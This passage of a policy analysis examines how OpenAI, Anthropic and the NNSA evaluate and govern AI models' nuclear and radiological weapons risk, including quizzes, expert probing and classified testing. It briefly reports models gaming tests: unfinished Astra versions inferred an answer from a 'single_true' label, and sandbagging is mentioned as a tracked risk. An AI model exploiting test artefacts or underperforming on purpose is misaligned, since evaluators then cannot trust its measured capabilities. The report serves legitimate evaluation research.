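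The last point is about measurement, so nuclear risk probably failed mainly on that criterion. The physical barriers may also have made the risk seem less plausible. Severity was clearly not the problem, since OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and gives this as its reason for putting nuclear research first.

The new category still has a definition, which covers a model that could meaningfully help someone to create a radiological threat, and one that could make it possible, or much quicker, to develop a nuclear threat or gain "access" to one without being detected. This definition suits nuclear weapons better than the old scale did. "Access" seems to include help with obtaining a weapon or its material as well as building one, and the mention of detection fits a secret state programme. The definition is also not limited to novices, so it could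 apply to a government with competent physicists, the kind of user that many experts think would benefit most.

The main change was in what OpenAI has to do about such an ability:

| | Biological and chemical weapons (tracked) | Nuclear and radiological weapons (research) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels | High and Critical | None, only a description of the ability |
| Testing | Before each release that the framework covers | OpenAI develops threat models and tests, and reviews the research periodically |
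| Consequence | Adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A "potential response": heighten safeguards and consider further action, in consultation with the US government |
| Publication | Scope of testing, evaluations and reasons for release, with each major release | Summaries of findings where feasible |

The change removed only the nuclear weapons threshold, which governed whether OpenAI could release a model at all. Its models were still supposed to refuse to help with nuclear weapons. In the same document, OpenAI says that it builds safeguards to stop its models from assisting with high-risk questions about building weapons, and that it tests how reliably the models refuse. An ordinary user would probably have noticed no difference.

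OpenAI had a fair argument for doing so. If the company can't measure whether a model has reached a nuclear threshold, the threshold offers little protection and may give the public false confidence. Under the old scale, OpenAI could have kept reporting a CBRN grade based almost entirely on biology.

However, government specialists have the access that OpenAI lacks, so OpenAI could have kept a nuclear threshold and let them judge whether a model had reached it. Its promise to consult the government is a partial step towards this, but OpenAI has not published what finding would delay or prevent a release. This omission is harder to defend than the decision not to track an ability that OpenAI cannot measure, because the company could say how a finding would affect a release without revealing anything secret.

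For tracked categories, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if it admits this publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the competitor. The research category has no such rule, and OpenAI has set no public conditions for relaxing its nuclear safeguards.

### The OpenAI framework now in force

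The April 2025 version of the framework appears to still be in force. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Axios also noted that most of the framework's text dates to 2023. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

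Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept using the 2025 framework. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that OpenAI's model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to that framework as the authority for the decision. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected, without making a binding promise, to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but the models evidently changed faster than the rules.

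OpenAI could name the level that Astra had reached in the announcement because it had published a Critical level for cyber skills. Outsiders could then compare its safeguards with what it had promised. OpenAI could not make an equivalent announcement about a model's nuclear ability, because nuclear risk is no longer one of its tracked categories.

OpenAI has added other checks since the summer. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Such a review could in principle stop a model because of nuclear risk even without a threshold, depending on the evidence that reaches the reviewers.

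### Anthropic's move from CBRN to chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the normal standard and ASL-3 as a stricter one for more capable models. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic (2024) required ASL-3 for models that could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The policy in this period set thresholds in two areas, CBRN weapons and AI that does AI research autonomously. Nuclear and radiological weapons were therefore among the triggers for stricter safeguards, at least in name.

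In March 2025 Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons (Anthropic, 2026). This suited nuclear weapons better than a threshold for individuals with modest skills, who would still lack the nuclear material. A model that crossed the new threshold would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3.

Anthropic has narrowed its description of what its ASL-3 safeguards are for. In October 2024, it said its planned safeguards against misuse particularly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) technologies. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards to some of its models in May 2025. In February 2026, it wrote that the ASL-3 standard for released models was "primarily about" chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. The standard may still cover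 nuclear weapons, but Anthropic did not say to what extent.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It explained that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the protections in the earlier policy, such as making its models robust against misuse by states. This matters for the kind of threshold Anthropic had added in March 2025, because a government trying to misuse a model would be much harder to stop than a lone novice.

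Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is to explain how the models' abilities, possible misuses and existing safeguards fit together, and to estimate the overall risk. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances. The company may remove passages from the public version for legal, public safety or other reasons, and nuclear findings would be obvious candidates.

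The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons, so a finding that a model has or has not crossed them is not an assessment of nuclear risk. Version 3.3 of the policy, from May 2026, revised the threshold for producing novel chemical or biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

It is less clear where nuclear and radiological risk now belongs in Anthropic's system. The names of its current thresholds do not include nuclear weapons, and they do not show whether Anthropic has stopped assessing nuclear ability under the policy or assesses it under another heading. Neither the version history nor the company's explanation of version 3.0 mentions a decision to remove nuclear weapons from the thresholds. Separately, Anthropic has worked with the NNSA to build a classifier for nuclear conversations.

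### Legal duties in California and the European Union

A company can change its own framework at any time, but some governments now require the largest developers to have one. California adopted the Transparency in Frontier AI Act after the governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier liability bill. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under its AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets both, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

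OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists CBRN as one of four risks that the company must assess and reduce, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks, and the acquisition and use of dangerous materials as well as the design of weapons. On a natural reading, this would include helping someone steal nuclear material, which experts regard as one of the gravest nuclear threats.

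The legal threshold for harm is also much lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. For legal purposes, OpenAI counts a risk if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The difference matters especially for radiological weapons. A device that contaminated a city centre might kill few people but cause more than a billion dollars of damage, so it could meet the legal definition while falling well short of the company's own definition of severe harm.

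But the document sets no specific nuclear threshold. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of CBRN risk. Tier 1 is for models that offer little more than public sources do, or give minor help to experts. Tier 2 is for models that enable novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 covers highly dangerous new threats, such as a new germ, and the fully automated production of a biological threat. A model that gave a novice substantial help with a known nuclear weapon would not clearly fit any of the three. OpenAI repeats its argument that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and promises more research and discussion with national security officials.

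OpenAI evidently believes that this is enough to comply. It says that it uses tiers to estimate risk "where appropriate and practicable", which lets it handle nuclear risk by expert judgement instead. Under its general rule, OpenAI must still add further protections or not release the model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable. But without a nuclear tier, outsiders can't easily tell what the company considers acceptable.

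The easiest duties to enforce concern openness. OpenAI has to publish its framework and report on the risks and safeguards of the models the laws cover. It must also determine which serious incidents it has to report to the authorities. It has undertaken to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. If it follows this procedure, the public should learn fairly quickly of any decision to add a nuclear tier or to drop nuclear weapons from the list of risks.

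Anthropic is subject to similar requirements and addresses them partly in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, so removing a word from one of that policy's thresholds would not release the company from a legal duty to assess the same risk.

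## How developers test nuclear knowledge without classified information

A company without access to weapons secrets can test part of what its models know about nuclear weapons. It can have a nuclear engineer write hard questions from unclassified material and count how many the model gets right, or let experts question the model freely and judge how dangerous the answers are. OpenAI did both in late 2024 and early 2025, when its safety policy still gave models a single grade for all CBRN weapons. It published a fairly detailed account of the tests.

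### The tests OpenAI gave to o3-mini

o3-mini was a small reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem in writing before it answered. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) compared it with o1, the reasoning model that the company had released in December 2024. Ten experts held free-form conversations with o3-mini and rated how much it could help someone make a weapon. The model also answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, a general set of 222 and an expert set of 87. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both.

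OpenAI tested two versions of the model. One had the same safety training as the public product. OpenAI had trained the other to help even with unsafe requests, and never released it.

Neither the experts nor the questions drew on classified information or Restricted Data. OpenAI says this "limits our ability to assess certain steps" in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's help. It concludes that, as far as unclassified tests could show, the released o3-mini could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon.

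### What the experts found

Scale, a company that supplies data and human testers to AI developers, recruited the experts. They learned OpenAI's four risk levels and took a 20-question quiz on them. Each expert then looked for points where the unrestricted o3-mini could help with a weapon, and graded every conversation using those levels.

The experts held 123 conversations and rated 61 low, 54 medium and 8 high. Other experts then reviewed the eight high ratings several times and lowered them all to medium or low. When OpenAI gave the released version the prompts from those eight conversations, every response was rated low, and most were refusals.

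A medium rating meant meaningful help to existing experts, so in at least 44% of the conversations a specialist thought the unrestricted model would be of some real use to another specialist. OpenAI's conclusion that o3-mini could not meaningfully help is consistent with these ratings only because it is about the released version, which refused to answer. The conclusion depends on the safety training as well as on gaps in the model's knowledge, and someone who got past the refusals might get some answers like those the experts rated medium.

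Expert probing, unlike a quiz, lets the tester follow up a vague answer, ask for a calculation, notice a mistake and see whether the model can correct it. A real weapons project would involve the same kind of back-and-forth. Experts can also find dangers that nobody thought to write a question about.

The weakness of these expert ratings is that they are opinions. The experts had no comparison group working without the model, so each had to guess how much a user could have found in a library. They also knew what to ask, which a novice would not. Any former weapons scientists among them had to keep their classified knowledge out of the ratings.

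The review of the ratings may also have been lopsided, since OpenAI describes repeated checks on the high ratings but none on the low ones. Reviewers may well have been right to lower all eight, because a fluent answer can impress someone who doesn't check it. But rechecking only the high ratings would miss any low ratings that should have been higher.

### The two sets of questions

The general set covers nuclear engineering, especially subjects relevant to stopping the spread of weapons, including reactor physics, radiation detection, enrichment, theft of material and the physics of weapons. OpenAI calls this set "contextual", a word it uses elsewhere for tests that provide background but do not decide a model's risk level. o3-mini did about as well on the set as o1.

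The expert set is meant to test more than recall. Its questions require tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations, and OpenAI describes the information in them as unclassified but potentially sensitive. o3-mini scored about 10% worse than o1 on this set. A smaller model might match a larger one on textbook facts but do worse on harder reasoning, although the gap is only about nine questions.

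OpenAI says it grouped the 87 questions into nine topics, though it lists ten. They cover radiation exposure, radiological devices, sabotage, acquiring radioactive material, avoiding detection, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices. Only enrichment and improvised nuclear devices are mainly about making a nuclear explosive. This balance is sensible if theft and sabotage are the gravest threats, as the experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops thought, but it makes the overall score a poor measure of what a model knows about nuclear weapons in particular. Each topic has fewer than ten questions on average, so a model could do very well on one and badly on another without much effect on the total.

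Developers often use multiple-choice questions because a computer can mark them in seconds and nobody has to judge whether an answer is nearly right. Two models can take the same test, and a company can repeat it throughout a model's training to see when the model's knowledge increases sharply.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent contamination, which happens when a model has seen the answers in training or looks them up during the test. Contamination became a bigger problem with deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web at length before it writes a report. In that system's card, OpenAI says that both nuclear sets are free of contamination because their questions cannot be found online. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are hard or the answers are correct. OpenAI could have had a second nuclear engineer check Hecla's work and reported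 how often the two agreed, without publishing the sensitive answer key.

OpenAI also reports no human score for Hecla's nuclear questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 74% did better or worse than a typical nuclear engineer would. For biology, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates take several of its tests, which makes that comparison possible.

### How far the scores can be trusted

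Deep research got 74% on the expert set, and that was the highest score when OpenAI published its card for the next model, GPT-4.5. If the 87 questions are a sample of all the questions that Hecla might have written, the standard formula gives the margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.74 and n = 87, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 83%. A score of 70% would have an interval of about 60% to 80%, which mostly overlaps the first. The four-point difference between the scores amounts to three or four questions. To halve the margin, Hecla would have had to write four times as many questions, or about 350.

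OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals differently. According to the o3-mini card, it normally treats the questions as fixed and measures only how much a model's results vary across repeated attempts at them. This shows how consistent the model is, but not how well it would do on different questions about the same subjects, which is what most readers want to know. OpenAI acknowledges that its method can understate the uncertainty for very small question sets.

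GPT-4.5 scored 9% higher on the expert set than GPT-4o, an older model, and OpenAI calls this a significant improvement. If the 9% means percentage points, the gain is about eight questions. Because both models answered the same questions, the comparison is more precise than one between two separate samples of this size, which could easily differ by that much through luck. Judging whether the gain was real would still require knowing how many questions each model got right that the other got wrong, and OpenAI gives only the overall difference.

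On the general set, deep research reached 77%, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points. That was only 3% better than o1, and OpenAI notes that every model except GPT-4o scored about the same. So by early 2025 the general set could hardly distinguish the newer models from each other, though it could still distinguish them from the older GPT-4o. The remaining questions may have been very difficult, or some of their listed answers may have been ambiguous or wrong.

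Guessing inflates all of these scores. If each question had four options, a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%. A model that could answer 65% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 74%.

### The nuclear results disappear

OpenAI reported less nuclear testing for deep research and GPT-4.5, the two models that followed o3-mini. It gave both models the same two sets of questions but described no expert conversations about nuclear weapons. It repeated almost word for word that it lacked classified information and that the model could not meaningfully help with a weapon. Ten experts had given that conclusion some support for o3-mini. For the later models, OpenAI based it only on the question sets and the physical difficulty of making a weapon.

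| Model | Date of card | Expert probing | General set (222 questions) | Expert set (87 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 10 experts, 123 conversations | Roughly equal to o1 | About 10% below o1 |
| Deep research | February 2025 | None reported | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | None reported | Roughly equal to o3-mini | 9% above GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No nuclear results | No nuclear results | No nuclear results |
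| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | No nuclear results | No nuclear results | No nuclear results |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No nuclear results | No nuclear results | No nuclear results |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) no longer includes scores on Hecla's nuclear questions. It describes five of OpenAI's own biology tests and further testing by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The closest it comes to a nuclear result is a brief account of work by Microsoft's AI red team, which spent several weeks attacking the model and covered "CBRN uplift for novices and experts" among other subjects. Microsoft found GPT-5 safer than its predecessor in that broad area, but the card gives no separate finding for nuclear weapons. The red team's work also didn't measure uplift directly, because it examined what the model would write under attack rather than what a person could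 then do with it.

In April 2025, between the GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 cards, OpenAI moved nuclear risk into its research category, for which it promises only to publish summaries of its findings when feasible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has updates on two other risks in that category, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on a test), but none on nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but reports no nuclear scores.

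OpenAI may have stopped giving its models the nuclear questions, or it may still do so privately. It says it keeps an internal report on Astra's safeguards, with details that could help attackers, so it may also hold unpublished nuclear findings. Secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold the quiz scores, because OpenAI published them three times in early 2025 and a single percentage is of no use to someone building a weapon. A better reason would be that the newer models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test no longer distinguishes between them, but that would still be worth reporting. OpenAI's published nuclear scores are for models that are now far behind the best ones, so readers cannot see how much the newer models have improved.

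Anthropic has the NNSA assess its models for nuclear risk instead of testing them alone. One of its system cards still has a section on radiological and nuclear risks, but it can be no more than a few paragraphs long, because the table of contents shows the chemical, nuclear and biological sections all starting on the same page. The biological section continues for several pages.

Public benchmarks don't test nuclear knowledge very well. OpenAI has used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a published set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, to test for dangerous knowledge. Despite its name, the set covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but not nuclear weapons, according to OpenAI.

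### Why a high score does not establish uplift

A quiz measures what a model knows, but not uplift, which is how much that knowledge helps a person. None of the answers in Hecla's question sets came from classified files. Some may have taken an experienced engineer to work out, but others may be easy to find with a short search. Deep research could search the web during the test, so part of its score may reflect information that a patient user could have found too. The score doesn't show how much time or skill the model would have saved that user.

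Multiple-choice questions also give the model help that someone planning a weapon would not have. Hecla's questions identify the problem and list the right answer among four options, while a real planner would have to work out which problem comes next and find the solution without a list. In biology, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures to require short answers, which it said made the test harder and more realistic.

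The choice of test can greatly affect how capable a model appears. OpenAI's deep research model scored 72% on a multiple-choice test of practical biology, better than about four in five of the specialists whom OpenAI used for comparison. On the rewritten questions about laboratory procedures, it scored only 28%, well below the specialists' median of 42%. The two tests used different questions, so the format can't explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who saw only the first score would have overestimated the model's ability to give laboratory advice. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI has published only multiple-choice scores.

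Models can also sometimes exploit a test. OpenAI recently retired a biology test in which models had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told how many did. By reading the transcripts, OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of Astra had inferred that only one worked, because a label in the test's software contained "single_true". Astra still failed every question, but a stronger model could have used the hint to improve its score without knowing any more biology.

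OpenAI points out in the deep research and GPT-4.5 system cards that even with a model that scored perfectly, someone would still face the physical obstacles to building a weapon. OpenAI applies this argument to both nuclear and radiological weapons, but it is good for nuclear weapons and much weaker for radiological ones.

### Why a low score may not rule it out

Refusals are the simplest reason for a misleadingly low score. Astra took a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons. It scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%, above the warning level. Astra's true ability is somewhere between the two scores.

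The same thing could happen with nuclear questions. OpenAI reported nuclear scores for versions of deep research and GPT-4.5 with safety training, and did not describe any adjustment for refusals. The effect was probably small at the time, since both versions of o3-mini had scored about the same on the general set. A model with stricter training might refuse far more often, so a developer that now gave Hecla's questions to its public product might mostly measure how often it refuses.

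Testers may also underestimate a model's ability, because better instructions, additional training, more time or software tools can raise its performance. This matters for nuclear work because so much of it is calculation. A model that picks the wrong option when it answers directly might get the right one if it could write and run a program.

An average score can hide the answers that matter most. A competent weapons team may need help with only one problem. If the model can solve that problem, its mistakes on the other 86 questions don't matter to the team. Results by topic would be more useful than the average, but Hecla's set has too few questions on each topic for those results to be reliable.

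The steps that an unclassified test has to leave out are probably among the most important, since the government keeps details secret largely because they would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's caveat about these steps is therefore probably more serious than the small gap in coverage it is usually taken to be. A model might do poorly on public trivia and still reason its way to classified information, and nobody at the company would recognise it.

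The answer key could also be wrong, because it relies on public literature that people who know better are not allowed to correct. If a published claim about weapons is false, a model that works out the truth will lose the mark for not repeating the error. OpenAI retired a biology test with a similar problem. The test, on DNA design, used another AI system's predictions as the correct answers, and OpenAI said a model might do well by "simply mimicking mistakes".

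Biologists can avoid this problem by running experiments. In several of the newer tests in the Astra card, the model has to predict laboratory results that scientists have measured but not yet published, so it can't look them up and the correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. The nuclear equivalent would be measurements from weapons tests, which governments hold.

### What a controlled trial of uplift would need

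To measure uplift, a researcher has to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't:

uplift = P(success with the model and ordinary sources) − P(success with ordinary sources alone)

P here stands for the probability of completing some task. Expert probing, quizzes and user surveys don't estimate the second probability. When seven biologists used o3-mini for a week to answer questions about biological threats, all told OpenAI that it was significantly more useful than the internet alone. Four said it sped up their searches and supplied information they would not have found online. They also reported that it sometimes invented details. People often misjudge how much a tool has helped them, and they can mistake a confident but wrong answer for progress.

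In a proper trial, the researcher would randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that the more talented ones didn't all end up with it. Both groups would get the same task, the same time and the same access to books and the internet. The group without the model would also have to avoid every other chatbot, including the AI summaries in search engines, or the trial would only compare one model with another. The group with the model would get a version that doesn't refuse, and some training in how to use it. Experts would then mark the work without knowing which group had produced it. The researcher would also decide in advance what difference would count as dangerous, because they might be tempted to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards.

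Trial participants have to resemble the people the developer is worried about. Students with one year of physics would suit a study of novices, but they would reveal little about a government laboratory. A state programme already has trained staff, so testing that threat would require qualified engineers. Since they might well succeed without help, the trial would probably measure how much time the model saved them.

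Such a trial has to be fairly large. If 30% of people can do a task with ordinary sources and 50% can do it with the model, a researcher needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the task is so hard that nobody in either group completes it, even a large trial will show no difference. This wouldn't prove that the model is harmless, because it may have helped people get much further before they failed.

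Developers can get around that problem by dividing the project into stages and measuring each separately, but the results are easy to misread. In an invented project with five independent stages, suppose people have a 50% chance of completing each stage without the model and a 70% chance with it. Their chance of finishing all five rises from about 3% to 17%, so a moderate gain at each stage becomes a large gain overall. If the project also has a sixth stage, obtaining the nuclear material, and everyone has a 1% chance of completing it with or without the model, the overall chance rises from about 0.03% to 0.17%. The model still makes success more than five times as likely, but the absolute gain falls from 14 percentage points to about 0.14. A company could truthfully report either the relative or the absolute gain, and readers would get very different impressions of the risk.

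The task is the hardest part to arrange. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a nuclear weapon, and a company could hardly ask them to design one on paper, since a good design might be Restricted Data. The closest precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory could run because the physicists had clearances and the laboratory employed people who could judge the design. But it had only one small team and no comparison group, and it took three years. A modern version would need many teams, half of them using an AI model, and the model would be out of date well before they finished, as happened in Anthropic's biology trial.

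A company could run a more modest trial on its own with lawful nuclear engineering tasks. Participants might calculate the shielding for a hospital's radiation source or find the error in a simulation of a civilian reactor. Any competent nuclear engineer could mark the results, and nothing would need to be kept secret. The trial would test whether a model lets an untrained person do work that normally takes a degree, which the quizzes cannot. It would not directly measure ability in weapons work, so the developer would have to argue that skill at the lawful tasks carries over to it.

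## How government nuclear agencies test models

Government weapons specialists can ask a model the questions that Jake Hecla had to leave out of OpenAI's question sets, and they can recognise a correct answer. But almost nobody else can see the results. In the United States, the NNSA does this work, and its best-documented tests are of Anthropic's Claude models.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The tests began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic had released the month before. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first reported them that November. By then the NNSA was moving on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, and the pilot programme was due to run until February 2025. Because both models were already public, the government could learn from the pilot what people might be getting from Claude, but the tests came too late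 to hold back either release.

The NNSA ran the tests in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, in one before. Amazon Web Services already offered Claude to its cloud customers and has a separate cloud for Top Secret government work. Anthropic relied on its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

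Testers need a classified environment because their questions can be as secret as the answers. A question about one step in a weapon's design suggests that the step matters, and a follow-up that corrects the model's mistake reveals more. A weapons scientist who typed either into the public version of Claude could be passing Restricted Data to a company with no authority to receive it. A copy of the model therefore runs on government-approved machines, where people with clearances question it, and the conversations stay on those machines.

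According to Anthropic, NNSA staff did the questioning over a year. Anthropic has not said who judged the answers, but it was presumably the NNSA or its laboratories, since nobody at the company could lawfully have compared them with weapons secrets.

The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, written at a classification level that the company's staff could receive, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. Otherwise, the company gets only high-level metrics and guidance, according to its system cards. It might learn that a model did worryingly well in some broad area, but not which answers raised the concern. This makes particular faults hard to fix, but a list of the model's most dangerous answers, marked by people who know which are correct, would itself contain sensitive weapons information.

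Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the results. They have not said how many questions the testers asked or whether the testers had a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests. They also have not said whether Claude ever produced classified information, whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more dangerous than its predecessor, or how much either model added to what a person could find in a library.

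In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Its public accounts since then have described the method behind the classifier. In August 2025 it said that the NNSA was still evaluating its models, but did not say which ones or whether the agency finishes before Anthropic releases them.

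### The 2024 memorandum

Questioning by experts over a year is too slow for checking every new model. In October 2024 President Biden signed the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told the DOE, acting mainly through the NNSA, to seek a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of models for nuclear and radiological risk. The department's 120-day deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

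The memorandum described the system it wanted in some detail:

- computing facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and secret information about threats
- automated evaluations, which the NNSA would update regularly
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely.

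The automated tests would test models for secret knowledge, roughly as Hecla's multiple-choice questions tested them for unclassified knowledge. The secret threat information might be the most valuable part, because it would let the NNSA ask about things real groups have tried to do, which company testers can't.

The legal arrangements matter because a developer has to give the government its weights, probably its most valuable property, or at least let the government run them. A commenter on a LessWrong forum post that reproduced the memorandum's opening predicted that at least one agency would quietly keep a copy of a model for its own use. This was only a guess, but a company's lawyers would probably consider the same risk. Open-weight models, which the memorandum also covered, don't raise this problem because the NNSA can download them.

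The wording was cautious, requiring the DOE to "seek to develop" the capability. The passage did not oblige any company to submit a model, and it did not specify what should happen if a model failed.

### What became of the instruction

The instruction is no longer in force. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum (NSM-25) and the guidance issued under it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened the government's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

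The new memorandum is mostly about getting advanced AI into military and intelligence work faster. Its public text gives nobody the job of testing models for nuclear risk, although three provisions come near it:

- **Partnerships:** the DOE and other agencies must form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming. The purpose is to protect American AI from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.
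- **A test range:** officials must plan computing facilities for national security, including a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money.
- **Standard methods:** the Secretary of War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence must produce standard ways to test AI for national security. The DOE is not among the authors.

The NNSA could use any of these to test a model's nuclear knowledge, but none requires it to. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September. The annex might contain a new instruction to the NNSA, and the public would not necessarily hear about it.

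The NNSA is no longer under orders to test AI models, but it is still allowed to, because the new memorandum leaves each department's legal powers unchanged. It had started testing Claude six months before Biden signed his memorandum. The Department of Energy page that puts the NNSA in charge of this testing is still online, and it also gives the department a role in coordinating the assessment of chemical, biological and other threats. The page has no clear date, so it may predate the new memorandum.

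Government funding is a better sign that the work continues. In December 2025, the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances computer upgrades across the federal government, began a $28.4 million investment in the NNSA. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* explains that the agency's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". About ten months after the deadline in Biden's memorandum, the NNSA apparently still could not do the rapid testing the memorandum had asked for.

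The money has to cover the AI project, a system for tracking wildfires near nuclear sites, and a tool for radiological emergencies. The fund does not publish the AI project's share. That share must also fund building and deploying the NNSA's own models, so only a small part of it may go to testing models built by others. At the fund's latest count, the NNSA had committed about $7.8 million of the total, and the work was on schedule.

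### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic, the NNSA's main testing partner, would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful use", and on March 4, 2026, the Department of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk. This barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Trump also told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. The dispute could affect the NNSA's joint work with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

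It is not publicly known whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude. An order to stop working with a product does not necessarily prohibit testing whether it is dangerous, though testing does require running it. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows exceptions of up to a year and lists "test and evaluation arrangements" as a possible reason for one.

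Relations have since improved. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reported that the White House chief of staff had personally approved a deal for the NSA to keep receiving Anthropic's models. In October, Anthropic committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and offered government buyers a 40% discount, according to its *Partnerships* page. But even during a contract dispute, the government needs to know whether Claude can help with a nuclear weapon, and a voluntary testing programme doesn't guarantee that it will find out.

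### The 2026 executive order is about cyber capability

Much of the recent news about secret government testing concerns a separate programme that tests models' cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up its classified benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how they work. A model that meets a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to its first approved users, called "trusted partners" in the order. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency not to be confused with the NNSA, helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on which models meet it.

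A model could know a great deal about nuclear weapons without meeting a threshold for cyber skills. Passing this review also does not mean that a model has passed a test of its nuclear weapons knowledge.

The White House finished the detailed framework for these voluntary reviews by early August and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA has a key role but that its deputy director did not say which companies are participating.

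No public information gives the NNSA a role in the framework. The order's benchmarks concern cyber capability, so there is no particular reason to assume that anyone passes models to the DOE's specialists. The NNSA could still have a role, since the text is secret and 30 days would be long enough to pass a model on.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the executive order and the national security memorandum, issued within days of each other, as a turn towards a more cautious policy. That seems right for cyber risk, but for nuclear risk the two documents removed a written instruction without publishing a replacement.

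### Other developers, and a bill to make testing compulsory

Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has publicly described NNSA tests of its models. OpenAI signed an agreement in August 2024, similar to one Anthropic signed, to let the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main AI testing body, check its models for national security risks before release. An agreement with the institute isn't evidence that the NNSA tested a company's models for nuclear weapons knowledge. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that a comprehensive evaluation of o3-mini would need the DOE's help, which implies that the model had not had one. The NNSA may have tested other companies' models without announcing it, and it could have tested open-weight models without telling their developers.

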